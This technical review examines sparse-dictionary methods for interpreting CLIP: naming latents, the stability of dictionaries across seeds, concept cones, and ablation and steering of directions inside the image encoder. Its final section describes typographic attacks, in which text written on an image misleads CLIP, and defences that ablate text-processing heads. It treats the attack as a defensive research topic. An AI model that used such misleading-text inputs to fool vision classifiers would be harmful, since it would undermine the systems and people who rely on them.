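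Now suppose that competition with other latents removes all values of 0.95 or below. The latent is then active for roughly the tenth of images with the most "dog" in them and for no captions. The images' advantage of 0.1 hardly affects the direction, but it lifts some images above the threshold while all captions stay below it. In a real autoencoder, the encoder's weights can also differ from the atom, so the encoder may respond more strongly to images even if the atom is exactly neutral.

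DN-CBM trains only on images, so it doesn't use latents for captions. But because its encoder wasn't trained on text, running the word "dog" through it would be a poor check of the latent called "dog". In an autoencoder trained on both images and captions, the atom closest to the word "dog" may belong to a latent that responds only to captions, so its name wouldn't describe what is in an image. Anyone who names latents in a mixed dictionary should first check which of them respond to images.

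### Different directions for the same concept

Thresholds may not be the only cause of the split. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, propose that CLIP represents a concept with one direction in images and another in text. In their model, a matching image and caption contain the same amounts w of each concept, but the directions p and q can differ:

image embedding = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

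text embedding = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ

If p₁ and q₁ point in different directions, an autoencoder with enough latents reconstructs both best by giving each its own atom. The same concept then activates one latent for pictures and another for captions. Lee and colleagues prove this for a simplified autoencoder in the limit of very sparse data. With too few latents, directions that lie close together have to share an atom, whether or not they represent the same concept.

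To test the idea, they trained separate autoencoders on the image and caption embeddings of MSCOCO. For each of 65 labeled kinds of object, including those with at least 50 pictures and 50 captions that mention them, they found the image latent and the caption latent that best identified it. The atoms of these two latents had an average cosine of only about 0.49. They also compared pairs of latents that tended to respond together. The average cosine between such pairs was 0.83 for two image autoencoders with different random seeds, 0.83 for two caption autoencoders, and 0.44 for an image autoencoder and a caption autoencoder.

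Some of this difference comes from poor estimates of the directions. When Lee and colleagues kept only the latents that reappeared most reliably after retraining, the cosine between images and captions rose to about 0.73. The modality gap also contributes. In their model, the average image embedding minus the average text embedding is a sum of the differences p − q, weighted by the average amounts of the concepts, so any gap means that some directions differ. But the model has no constant offset, and part of the real gap could be a shift unrelated to particular concepts.

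Earlier researchers had tried to make one latent respond to both images and text by adding a term to the training loss. Lee and colleagues show that if a concept's image and text directions have a cosine of ρ, the best shared atom lies halfway between them and leaves a fraction (1 − ρ)/2 of the concept's squared length unexplained for each kind of input. At a cosine of 0.49, that is about 26%.

Their remedy is to train the two autoencoders separately and pair the latents afterward. They record how strongly each image latent and each caption latent respond together on matching pairs, then use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. The atoms don't change. The table compares the results with those of a shared autoencoder. The last two columns come from comparing coefficients, not rebuilt embeddings:

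| Training | Object categories paired correctly, of 65 | Correct caption ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared autoencoder | 16 | 6.1% | 15.7% |
| Shared, with iso-energy alignment loss | 18 | 4.7% | 13.0% |
| Shared, with group-sparse loss | 5 | 7.1% | 26.6% |
| Separate, paired afterward | 29 | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Pairing afterward was best at matching categories and finding captions, and it kept the reconstruction as good as before. It still missed 36 of the 65 categories, under a strict count that treats a pairing with a near-duplicate of the right latent as a miss. A one-to-one pairing may also be the wrong goal, since Papadimitriou and colleagues found that an image latent for surfboards was linked to a group of caption latents with related descriptions.

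A mismatch that differs for each concept is more serious for naming than a constant gap, because it can change how words rank as matches for an atom. The right word is guaranteed to be the closest match only if its angle to the atom is less than half its angle to every other word. A cosine of 0.49 corresponds to an angle of 61 degrees, so every other word would have to be at least 122 degrees from the right one, and no realistic word list comes close to that.

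The right word can still have the highest cosine most of the time. Suppose "dog" and "wolf" have a cosine of 0.8, and the image atom for dogs has a cosine of 0.49 with "dog". If the mismatch between the atom and "dog" is unrelated to the difference between the two words, the atom's cosine with "wolf" is 0.49 × 0.8, or 0.39. The margin is then 0.10, instead of the 0.20 it would be if the atom matched "dog" exactly, so a small additional error could produce the wrong name. This would explain why Rao and colleagues found many good names but less accurate ones at low cosines. It also suggests that a cosine around 0.5 can be normal for a correct name, which fits the cutoff of 0.42 that Zaigrajew and colleagues chose by inspection.

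Lee and colleagues' pairing of image and caption latents suggests another way to name image latents. Each image latent could take its name from the caption latent that responds to the matching captions, so that words are compared only with text. In one of their examples, an image latent and a caption latent both respond to baseball, with a correlation of 0.67, although their atoms have a cosine of only 0.58. The image latent's name would then depend on the captions that accompany baseball pictures instead of the angle between the two atoms. This method would require captioned images, which DN-CBM does not need, and a wrong pairing would give the image latent a wrong name.

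## Whether the same dictionary comes back

A correct name for a latent is of limited use if the latent disappears when someone retrains the autoencoder. This can happen even when reconstruction error is low, because many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same embeddings equally well. The problem is called non-identifiability, meaning the data alone don't determine which dictionary is right.

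Suppose the part of an embedding that records color is a point on a circle, with every hue equally common. A dictionary of four atoms at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees rebuilds every hue exactly, using at most two positive coefficients for each. A dictionary with atoms at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees has the same error, sparsity and average total weight, but none of its atoms has a cosine above 0.71 with any atom in the first. An autoencoder could learn either dictionary, depending on its random starting weights.

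Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, produced this effect with artificial data. They made each data point by adding up 8 of 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty of the directions were unrelated, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Autoencoders trained with different random seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but latents for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs.

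### Retraining with another seed

Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this on SigLIP 2. They trained five BatchTopK autoencoders with 4,096 latents on the same embeddings, changing only the seed. To compare two dictionaries, they used the Hungarian algorithm to pair each atom d in one with an atom d′ in the other, so that the average similarity is as high as possible:

stability = max over pairings of (d₁ · d′₁ + d₂ · d′₂ + … + dₙ · d′ₙ) / n

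where d′ᵢ is the atom paired with dᵢ. Identical dictionaries score 1, even if their atoms are in a different order.

Stability averaged only 0.16. But 512 of the latents accounted for about 99% of the total coefficient weight, and stability rose to 0.92 when the researchers compared only the 512 most used latents from each run. They conclude that the frequently used latents are reliable and that almost all the instability comes from latents that contribute little to reconstruction.

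The overall score of 0.16 is close to chance. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies autoencoders to neural networks for physics, compares its stability scores with those of two random dictionaries of the same size. In a space of about a thousand dimensions, two random dictionaries with 4,096 atoms would score roughly 0.1. If the top 512 atoms average 0.92, the other 3,584 can average at most about 0.05, so as a group these rarely used atoms match no better than random directions.

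The score of 0.92 may be slightly too high. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that atoms look alike if they all contain the average embedding. Papadimitriou and colleagues' formula for rebuilding an embedding has no constant offset, so their atoms have to supply this average. If the average gave unrelated atoms a cosine of 0.3, as it does for CLIP's image embeddings, the score would be about 0.89 without it. That is still high, and it fits the average cosine of 0.83 that Lee and colleagues found between matching latents of two image autoencoders.

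Papadimitriou and colleagues also varied the training data, using seven mixtures from five images per caption to five captions per image. The mixture changed how many latents responded to images and how many to captions, but the most used latents stayed much the same. The evidence that they did is a set of two-dimensional maps of the atoms, which are harder to judge than a stability score. All the mixtures came from MSCOCO, so the test doesn't show what would happen with different kinds of pictures.

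In *Archetypal SAE* (2025), Fel, Lubana and colleagues report a stability of about 0.5 for TopK autoencoders trained on DINOv2 with different seeds. Changing 5 or 10% of the training data had a similar effect. Their remedy is to require every atom to be a weighted average of real data points, or close to one. Brzozowski and Chung found that the improvement came from something else: every run started with the same atoms. They repeated the comparison on DINOv2's representations of image patches from pictures of rabbits:

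| Autoencoder | Starting atoms | Stability | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random | 0.57 | 57% |
| Archetypal | Same in every run | 0.76 | 54% |
| Ordinary | Same in every run | 0.93 | 57% |

With the same starting atoms, the ordinary autoencoder was more stable than the archetypal one. But agreement between runs that start from the same atoms is weak evidence that those atoms fit the data better than others. Papadimitriou and colleagues used random starting weights, so the agreement between their runs on the most used latents is better evidence.

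### Rare concepts such as yaks

Papadimitriou and colleagues found many rarely used latents that responded to something recognizable, such as yaks or Valentine's Day hearts. The most used latents tended to stand for broader concepts, such as "red" or "two women". They ranked latents by average coefficient, so even a latent that responded strongly to every yak would rank low, because most pictures contain no yaks.

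Some rare latents are meaningful, but each training run seems to produce a different set of them. One autoencoder might have a latent for yaks, while another represents the same picture with latents for cattle, long fur and mountains. So a missing yak latent is poor evidence that CLIP has no concept of a yak. This instability matters most to people looking for unusual content, because summaries of large collections depend mainly on common latents.

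Experiments on language models suggest that rarity only partly explains why some latents don't reappear across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They counted a latent as present in another run if that run had an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. These unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones. Removing them damaged reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their rarity.

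*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the best single predictor of a latent's stability was how crowded its neighborhood is. Crowding alone separated stable from unstable latents with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.86, compared with 0.61 for how often a latent is active. A yak latent would probably do badly on both measures, because it is rare and has close neighbors such as cattle and sheep.

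Unstable latents aren't just noise, since their atoms from one of Gerasimov and colleagues' runs lay in nearly the same subspace as those from the others, as in the hue example. More training made more latents stable, but about 8% were still unstable after ten billion words and word pieces. Pooling atoms from several runs and keeping those that recurred most often gave a more stable dictionary with about the same explained variance, but this would discard a latent that only one run had found, such as one for yaks.

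Stability also depends on the type of autoencoder. With about 60 active latents, 81% of latents were stable with an L1 penalty and 52% with TopK, though the L1 version explained less variance (83% against 89%). DN-CBM uses an L1 penalty, so its latents may reappear more reliably than those of newer designs. But Brzozowski and Chung note that other researchers have found TopK more stable. In *Aligned Training* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung improved the stability of both types by tying each latent's encoder vector to its atom.

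### What a fixed word list settles

SpLiCE has no random seed, so the same CLIP model, word list and settings always produce the same atoms and, apart from small errors in the solver, the same coefficients.

The choice of settings still leaves room for ambiguity when words are similar. Suppose "sofa" and "couch" have a cosine of 0.8 after centering, and an image has dot products of 0.30 with "sofa" and 0.28 with "couch". No other word fits. The table shows SpLiCE's coefficients for this image and after three small changes:

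| Setting | "sofa" | "couch" |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |
| λ = 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| λ = 0.25, dot products changed to 0.28 and 0.30 | 0 | 0.05 |
| λ = 0.25, "sofa" removed from the list | – | 0.03 |

A shift of 0.02 in the dot products is enough to replace one word with the other. Subtracting the average of a different set of photographs could cause such a shift, because it changes every image's dot products with the words. Changing the word list can also cause one, even if both words stay on it. Bhalla and colleagues subtract the average word embedding from each word's embedding, so adding or removing other words slightly moves every atom.

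Swapping "sofa" for "couch" does no harm to someone reading a description, but it can distort a comparison of datasets, because a difference in the weight of "sofa" could come from the settings instead of the pictures. Bhalla and colleagues judged changes to the list by accuracy and cosine similarity, neither of which measures whether the same words come back.

An example by Peirone and colleagues comes closest to a direct measurement. They took two similar videos, set the weight of one concept to zero, rescaled the other weights, and measured how much the similarity between the videos changed. The similarity dropped noticeably with SpLiCE's weights but hardly at all with GRACE's. Peirone and colleagues attribute the drop to SpLiCE putting most of the weight on a few concepts.

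The arithmetic supports this explanation. If two videos have identical weights of 0.8 and 0.6 on two words, removing the larger weight from one video lowers their cosine from 1 to 0.6. If the weights are spread evenly over 25 words, removing one lowers it only to 0.98. But this is a single pair of videos, and deleting a word by hand doesn't show how often words change in practice. A better test would be to decompose the same images using averages from two photo collections and count the words that the descriptions share. There seems to be no such published test.

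### Concept cones

If low error can't single out a dictionary, some other standard has to. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi propose one in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025). They argue that concept bottleneck models trained on labeled concepts and sparse autoencoders do the same basic thing: they choose a set of directions and describe inputs with nonnegative amounts of them. The sums that a dictionary can form in this way make up its cone:

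cone(C) = all vectors w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ, with every w at least zero

In two dimensions, the cone of two atoms is the wedge between them. The containment test asks whether the cone of an autoencoder includes the directions that a supervised model learned for human concepts. For each such direction, Rocchi and colleagues minimize SpLiCE's objective, with the direction in place of the image embedding and the autoencoder's atoms in place of the words. Coverage is the total squared length of the rebuilt directions divided by that of the originals. Rocchi and colleagues add three other kinds of measure:

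- Alignment is how strongly each latent correlates with its best-matching human concept, either in direction or in the images that activate it.
- R² is how well a linear formula predicts the supervised model's concept scores from all the latents together.
- F1 compares the 20 strongest concepts for an image with those matched to its 20 strongest latents.

Coverage can be high even if no atom matches a concept, because a direction halfway between two atoms is inside their cone. Coverage also can't distinguish the two dictionaries for hues, because the cone of each is the whole plane.

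Rocchi and colleagues ran the test on ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and DINOv2, but not on CLIP. The supervised models used 168 attributes for the bird photographs in CUB and 3,545 concepts for ImageNet. By default, the autoencoders had twice as many latents as the embedding has numbers, with 0.5% of them active. The table compares trained TopK autoencoders with untrained, random ones on ImageNet:

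| Model | Coverage, trained | Coverage, random | R², trained | R², random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| DINOv2 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

Random atoms covered the human concepts far better than trained ones. Rocchi and colleagues explain that random atoms point in more varied directions, so their cone is larger. With twice as many random atoms as dimensions, there is a 50% chance that the cone is the entire space. Coverage is therefore a poor test of whether an autoencoder has found human concepts, and the trained autoencoders mostly failed it at the default settings. R² is more informative because the trained autoencoders clearly beat the random ones on it.

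### The best sparsity and dictionary size

Rocchi and colleagues recommend moderate sparsity and a dictionary about twice the size of the embedding. Their text gives the best range of active latents as about 0.01 to 0.05%, but their tables show that these numbers are fractions, so the range is 1 to 5%. The table combines their two sets of experiments for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with the number of active latents calculated from the fractions:

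| Latents | Active per image | Coverage | R² | Alignment of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 10 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| 8,192 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| 4,096 | 20 | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| 8,192 | 41 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| 16,384 | 82 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| 8,192 | 98 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| 8,192 | 410 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| 8,192 | 819 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.15 |

The results support the recommended sparsity better than the recommended size. With 8,192 latents, R² was highest when about 1 to 2% were active. But coverage and R² kept rising as the dictionary grew well beyond twice the embedding's size, while individual latents became less aligned with single concepts. The size experiments also kept the fraction of active latents fixed, so larger dictionaries had more active latents per image. Coverage was about the same across sizes when the number of active latents was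 similar, so most of its apparent dependence on size comes from that number.

### Whether human concepts are a fair reference

The standard is based on the assumption that a good dictionary should contain at least some of the concepts people label. To check this, Rocchi and colleagues replaced the supervised model for CUB with an untrained one with the same number of concepts. R² fell from 0.96 to 0.71, F1 from 0.09 to 0.01 and coverage from 0.25 to 0.10. They take this as support for using human concepts as a reference.

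Comparing against an untrained model is too easy a check, because its directions have nothing to do with the images. A better control would train the model on meaningless labels, such as arbitrary groups of bird species. If an autoencoder matched those directions equally well, the scores would reflect differences between species rather than human concepts. This is plausible because every image of a species has the same labels. The "human concepts" for ImageNet are also less human than the name suggests, because a model that accepts images and text labeled the images.

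The scores also depend on how many concepts the reference has. In a test on pictures of huskies and wolves, Rocchi and colleagues cut the reference from 70 concepts to 10 while keeping the autoencoder unchanged. Coverage fell from 0.71 to 0.57, and both kinds of alignment fell too. Training the supervised model differently changed the scores but mostly preserved the ranking of the autoencoders. Human concepts are thus a reasonable reference for comparing autoencoders on the same list, but a single score means little by itself. Rocchi and colleagues also warn that the labels are biased and incomplete, and that no one measure is enough.

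Agreement with human concepts doesn't make individual latents reproducible either. For DINOv2 on ImageNet, R² varied by less than 0.001 between three seeds, although Fel and colleagues found a stability of only about 0.5 for TopK autoencoders on the same model. The settings differed, but the results are compatible because a linear formula can make the same predictions from different sets of latents. The information in a dictionary can therefore be reproducible even when many of its atoms change between seeds.

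## Whether named directions cause what the model does

Suppose someone sets the coefficient for "glasses" to zero and a classifier stops recognizing glasses. The result could support any of three claims, which differ a great deal in strength:

- A classifier built on the coefficients uses the one for "glasses".
- Removing the "glasses" direction from the image embedding changes CLIP's own zero-shot predictions.
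- CLIP's image encoder uses the direction internally while it computes the embedding.

Most experiments with word lists and named latents test only the classifier or the finished embedding. To test the encoder, researchers have to change something in its inner layers.

### Why almost every ablation has an effect

Let t₁ and t₂ be the text embeddings of two classes, such as "a person wearing glasses" and "a person", and let d = t₁ − t₂. Zero-shot classification prefers the first class if d · z is positive, where z is the image embedding. Like the single-class score at the start of the report, d · z splits into one term for each part of z = b + w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ + r:

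d · z = d · b + w₁(d · c₁) + … + wₙ(d · cₙ) + d · r

This is the first class's lead before z is scaled to length one. The scaling divides every lead by the same positive number, so it doesn't change which class scores highest. Setting w₁ to zero changes the lead by −w₁(d · c₁). This change is zero only if w₁ was already zero or c₁ is perpendicular to d, and in practice hardly any atom is exactly perpendicular to d.

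In this invented example, the image shows a person with glasses and a hat:

| Part of the embedding | Coefficient | Dot product with d | Contribution to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average image | – | – | −0.040 |
| "eyewear" | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.030 |
| "hat" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| "portrait" | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| Residual | – | – | 0.005 |
| Total | | | 0.015 |

Removing "eyewear" lowers the lead to −0.015, which changes the prediction. Removing "hat" and "portrait" together also changes it, lowering the lead to −0.005, although neither word is related to glasses. A changed prediction by itself is therefore weak evidence that an atom's name is accurate.

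One useful control is to remove a random direction of the same size. This test is fairly easy to pass because a random direction in 512 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with d. Removing other words with similar coefficients is a harder test. A second control is to measure performance on tasks that the edit should not affect, such as recognizing gender after removing "glasses".

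If the edited sum replaces the whole embedding, the measured change includes the effect of losing the residual as well as the effect of the edit. Comparing the edited sum with the unedited sum avoids this problem. Subtracting w₁c₁ from the original embedding also avoids it, because the residual stays in place, but SpLiCE's penalty makes its coefficients too small for this to remove a concept fully. In the earlier example, subtracting 0.747 × "tiger" from the image embedding still leaves a dot product of 0.25 with "tiger".

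### Removing glasses and backgrounds with SpLiCE

Bhalla and colleagues tried such an edit on CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities' faces. They set the coefficients for "eyewear" and "glasses" to zero, then measured how well both a zero-shot classifier on the rebuilt embeddings and a linear probe on the coefficients recognized glasses and gender.

| Classifier | Glasses | Gender |
|---|---|---|
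| CLIP, zero-shot | 91% | 98% |
| SpLiCE, zero-shot | 88% | 97% |
| SpLiCE, zero-shot, after the edit | 69% | 96% |
| Probe on SpLiCE's coefficients | 88% | 89% |
| Probe after the edit | 59% | 85% |

The zero-shot edit should be compared with SpLiCE's 88% rather than CLIP's 91%, because the residual is missing both before and after the edit. The edit lowered accuracy on glasses by 19 points and accuracy on gender by one. It was less precise with the probe, lowering accuracy on gender by four points. Some of that loss may be legitimate, because the probe could have learned to use glasses as a clue to gender.

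The edit made the existing classifiers less able to use information about glasses, which is a weaker result than the surgical removal Bhalla and colleagues describe. If half of the test pictures show glasses, guessing gives 50% accuracy, so the zero-shot classifier kept about half of its advantage over guessing. A new probe trained on the edited coefficients might do better, since it could rely on other words associated with glasses. Bhalla and colleagues don't compare the edit with removing two other words, although the small change in gender accuracy suggests that the effect is specific.

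Their other edit uses Waterbirds, a dataset whose training images usually show water birds on water and land birds on land. They trained a probe on SpLiCE's coefficients, then removed "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and every two-word phrase containing "forest". Accuracy for water birds on land rose from 48% to 60%, while accuracy for land birds on land fell only from 98% to 97%.

These words therefore contributed to the probe's mistakes. But the researchers report results only for the two groups with land backgrounds. They left in any words for water, so the probe may still have mistaken land birds on water for water birds. Even after the edit, it misclassified 40% of the water birds on land, so either other coefficients also carried information about the background or the birds themselves were hard to recognize.

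### Keeping or removing DN-CBM's bird latents

Rao and colleagues ran a similar test on Waterbirds-100, a version of Waterbirds in which every training image has the matching background. They used the probe mentioned earlier, which has five latents for each class, and sorted these latents by name. Some had bird names, such as "sparrow" and "gull". The others were "forest" and "clic" for land birds and "landing", "beach" and "canoeing" for water birds. One edit kept only the bird latents, and the other removed only those.

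| Test images | Before | Only bird latents | No bird latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds on land | 98.6% | 96.8% | 95.0% |
| Land birds on water | 71.3% | 86.6% | 28.5% |
| Water birds on water | 93.3% | 91.4% | 85.8% |
| Water birds on land | 57.5% | 71.3% | 28.8% |
| All | 82.8% | 89.4% | 60.8% |

The reverse edit makes this experiment more convincing because it lowered accuracy on unusual backgrounds. If removing latents improved accuracy there regardless of which ones were removed, both edits would have raised it. Without its bird latents, the classifier was wrong about 71% of the time when bird and background didn't match, as one would expect if it relied mostly on the background. Rao and colleagues chose the latents by their names alone, so the results are also evidence that the names are accurate, at least for these ten latents as a group.

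With only bird latents left, however, the classifier still recognized more of the water birds on water (91.4%) than on land (71.3%). The latents called "gull" and "ducks" may respond partly to water, perhaps because most of the gulls and ducks in the autoencoder's training images were near it. Alternatively, CLIP may recognize these birds less reliably in a forest. Testing the latents on pictures of lakes without birds would help distinguish these explanations.

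DN-CBM's gain of 13.8 points for water birds on land is not directly comparable with SpLiCE's gain of 12 points because the two experiments differ in too many ways. Rao and colleagues used a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, while Bhalla and colleagues used a vision transformer. The background perfectly predicted the type of bird in the training images for DN-CBM's probe, but apparently not in those for SpLiCE's. The edits differed even more, since Rao and colleagues removed every latent without a bird name from a classifier that had only ten latents, whereas Bhalla and colleagues removed a few words for land from a dictionary of 15,000. A fair comparison would use the same embeddings and classifier, and remove atoms from both dictionaries by the same rule.

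### Ablating concepts in EZPC

Ozdemir and colleagues used a random control when they tested EZPC, their method that adds up one contribution per concept to get a class score. For a sample of 5,000 ImageNet images, they subtracted the largest contributions and checked whether the predicted class changed:

| Concepts removed | Average drop in score | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.031 | 5.9% |
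| Top 3 | 0.082 | 9.9% |
| Top 5 | 0.126 | 13.2% |
| Top 10 | 0.226 | 16.9% |
| Random 10 | – | 1.4% |

They conclude that CLIP causally uses these concepts in its decisions. The experiment can't show this, because it changes EZPC's score and not CLIP itself. The two models agree on 92.9% of predictions on these 100 classes, but they could reach the same answers in different ways. The score also has to drop by the sum of the contributions subtracted, so the drop is not really an experimental finding.

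The comparison with random concepts is informative but unbalanced. The top ten are the concepts that contribute most to the score, so removing them lowers it much more than removing ten at random. A better control would remove enough lower-ranked concepts to lower the score by the same 0.226.

The share of changed predictions is surprisingly low. EZPC's training makes the differences between its class scores match those between CLIP's cosines, and the leading class is typically ahead by only a few hundredths. Lowering only that class's score by 0.226 would therefore change nearly every prediction. Since 83% stayed the same, the removal probably lowered the scores of competing classes by similar amounts. The concepts with the largest contributions would then be mostly ones that many classes share, which don't explain well why one class scored higher than another. Ranking concepts by their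 contribution to the lead, as in the formula above, would avoid this problem.

### Why words don't reach the inner layers

All these edits happen after CLIP has finished processing the image. Finding out what the encoder uses during processing requires directions in its inner layers, where the two kinds of dictionary differ.

The image encoder in many versions of CLIP is a vision transformer. It divides an image into patches and represents each patch by a vector called a token. An extra token, the class token, collects information about the whole image. Each layer adds a vector to every token, and the running total is called the residual stream. At the end, a matrix P converts the class token into the image embedding. In the version called ViT-B/32, each token has 768 numbers and the embedding has 512.

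CLIP's text embeddings exist only in the space after P. Training aligns the final outputs of the two encoders but not their inner layers, so the text embedding of "snow" doesn't provide a vector to look for in the middle of the image encoder. A sparse autoencoder can be trained on any layer because it needs only a collection of vectors to reconstruct. In the inner layers, however, its latents can't be named after the nearest word embedding, so researchers have to interpret them from the images that activate them, from labeled data, or from their effects on the output.

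SITH, the method by Gentile and colleagues that describes CLIP's weights, carries words part of the way back. An attention head takes a weighted average x of the tokens and multiplies it by a matrix W. Singular value decomposition writes this matrix as

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The dot product of x with v₁ determines how strongly the head responds, u₁ is the direction it adds to the residual stream, and σ₁ sets the overall strength. Because the residual stream is a sum and P is a matrix, the head's direct contribution to the image embedding is, apart from a rescaling step,

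σ₁(v₁ · x)Pu₁ + σ₂(v₂ · x)Pu₂ + …

The vectors Pu₁, Pu₂ and so on lie in the same space as the text embeddings, so SITH can describe each one in words without using any images. Someone who wants the model to rely less on a concept can lower the matching σ, which changes the encoder itself and so affects every image.

Such an edit gets closer to the encoder's computation than deleting a coefficient from a finished embedding. But the words describe only what the head adds directly to the output. Later layers also receive this contribution and can change it, so the words describe a head more reliably when it is near the end of the network.

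### Steering latents inside the encoder

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with 49,152 latents each on every layer of CLIP's ViT-B/32. To steer a latent, they replaced its value with a chosen number in all patches and ran the rest of the encoder. They compared the resulting image embedding with the embeddings of 5,000 words and used softmax to turn the similarities into probabilities.

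The steerability score adds up the squared changes in these probabilities. If steering moves all the probability evenly onto n words, the score is about 1/n, so a score above 0.10 roughly means that fewer than ten words share the effect. In the last layer, 1,322 of 12,000 latents scored above 0.10 when set to 150, and higher values changed nothing further. About 100 of them moved all the probability to a single word. For example, a latent for dragons made "dragon" the only likely word. Another latent, called "apache", spread the probability over "aircraft", "rescue" and other helicopter-related words.

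The result shows that steering can control CLIP's output, but it is weaker evidence of how CLIP normally works. A strong enough push in any direction makes the class token point almost entirely that way, and CLIP then scores the nearest word highest. Steerability is also not specific to learned latents. Joseph and colleagues found that a similar share of the encoder's ordinary neurons were steerable, although the neurons they examined responded to mixtures of unrelated things.

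The autoencoder's main advantage here is its size. In samples of a quarter of the latents and a quarter of the neurons, steering latents reached about 550 of the 5,000 words and steering neurons reached about 50. But the autoencoder has 64 times as many latents as the layer has neurons, so each sampled neuron reached more words on average than each sampled latent.

### Ablating latents inside the encoder

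Ablation is a better test of normal use because it removes something the encoder computed instead of adding an extreme value. Joseph and colleagues looked for latents that respond to a misleading clue, such as blond hair when the task is to recognize gender. For each layer, they selected the latents whose average value was higher by some margin in images with the clue than in images without it. They set these latents to zero and tuned the margin on separate images. The table gives the best results, with accuracy measured on the group that did worst:

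| Task | CLIP | Best ablation | Best ablation, allowing losses in other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, removing blond hair | 77.8% | 81.1% (layers 7 and 8) | 86.7% (layer 9) |
| Waterbirds, removing the background | 22.4% | 24.6% (layer 2) | 36.6% (layer 5) |

The layers are numbered from 0 to 11. For the last column, Joseph and colleagues accepted a drop of up to 4% in the other groups.

Ablating random latents never changed the worst group's accuracy by more than about one point on gender or a fraction of a point on Waterbirds. The SpLiCE and DN-CBM experiments lack this kind of control. It is a lenient control, though, because most latents are inactive for most images, and setting an inactive latent to zero changes nothing. Random latents that are active as often and as strongly as the selected ones would make a fairer comparison.

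The improvements under the stricter rule are also small. All the reported accuracies for the worst group on gender are multiples of 1/180, so this group probably has 180 images, and the rise from 77.8% to 81.1% means six more were classified correctly. Joseph and colleagues highlight the best result from about a dozen layers and several autoencoders, so a gain of this size is more likely to arise by chance. Still, ablation helped slightly in every layer on this task, so the effect is probably real. Joseph and colleagues suggest that the encoder separates backgrounds in its early layers and local details such as hair in later ones, but the differences are too small to establish this.

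These experiments support the claim that the encoder uses the ablated directions internally, at least as a group. They don't test the latents' names, because the researchers chose the latents using labeled groups of images. Choosing them this way may be sensible for someone who wants to fix a model, because selecting atoms by name alone could miss some that matter. SpLiCE often gives a word a zero coefficient when its concept is present, and a latent's name can be too narrow.

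### Text written on images

The largest effects inside the encoder involve typographic attacks, in which writing "tiger" on a picture of something else can make CLIP classify it as a tiger. Editing the finished embedding is poorly suited to this problem because SpLiCE can use the atom "tiger" for both a real tiger and the written word. In one of Bhalla and colleagues' examples, the decomposition of a street scene included the words on a sign. Deleting the "tiger" coefficient would remove the animal along with the text, whereas the encoder may process the two separately before it produces the final embedding.

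Joseph and colleagues compared ordinary images with copies that had text added. They found 495 latents, about 1% of the last layer's dictionary, that responded more to the copies or had atoms similar to those of latents that did. Ablating these latents raised accuracy on three sets of attacked images from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%. It lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images by 0.7 points.

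Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, traced the effect to particular attention heads. They trained a sparse dictionary with a separate encoder for each head in the last fifth of the network's layers. Latents that respond to text have a telltale property: the images that activate them have little in common except the writing. Their clarity, the average similarity among these images, is therefore low. A second measure adds text to images at known positions and calculates how much each patch contributes to a latent's value:

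text attribution = A / (A + B)

where A is the average positive contribution of patches with text and B that of the other patches. Liu and colleagues averaged each measure over all the latents of a head. In the late layers, heads with low clarity tended to have high text attribution, which is good evidence that both measures pick out heads that process text.

They then changed these heads so that the class token no longer received anything from the image patches through them. The table shows accuracy at recognizing the object, averaged over five versions of CLIP:

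| Treatment | Ordinary images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Heads chosen by Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Heads chosen by clarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Heads chosen by text attribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |

RTA-100, Disentangling and PAINT are sets of images that contain misleading text. Dyslexify is an earlier method that makes the same change to attention but chooses the heads from their attention patterns and labeled images, so the comparison with Dyslexify mostly tests the choice of heads. The sparse dictionary clearly helped on RTA-100 and Disentangling but made little difference on PAINT.

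For heads chosen by clarity, blocking a head only when its output is unusually strong reduced the drop in accuracy on ordinary images from 1.0 to 0.2 points. It also reduced the benefit, as accuracy on Disentangling fell from 82.4% to 76.8%.

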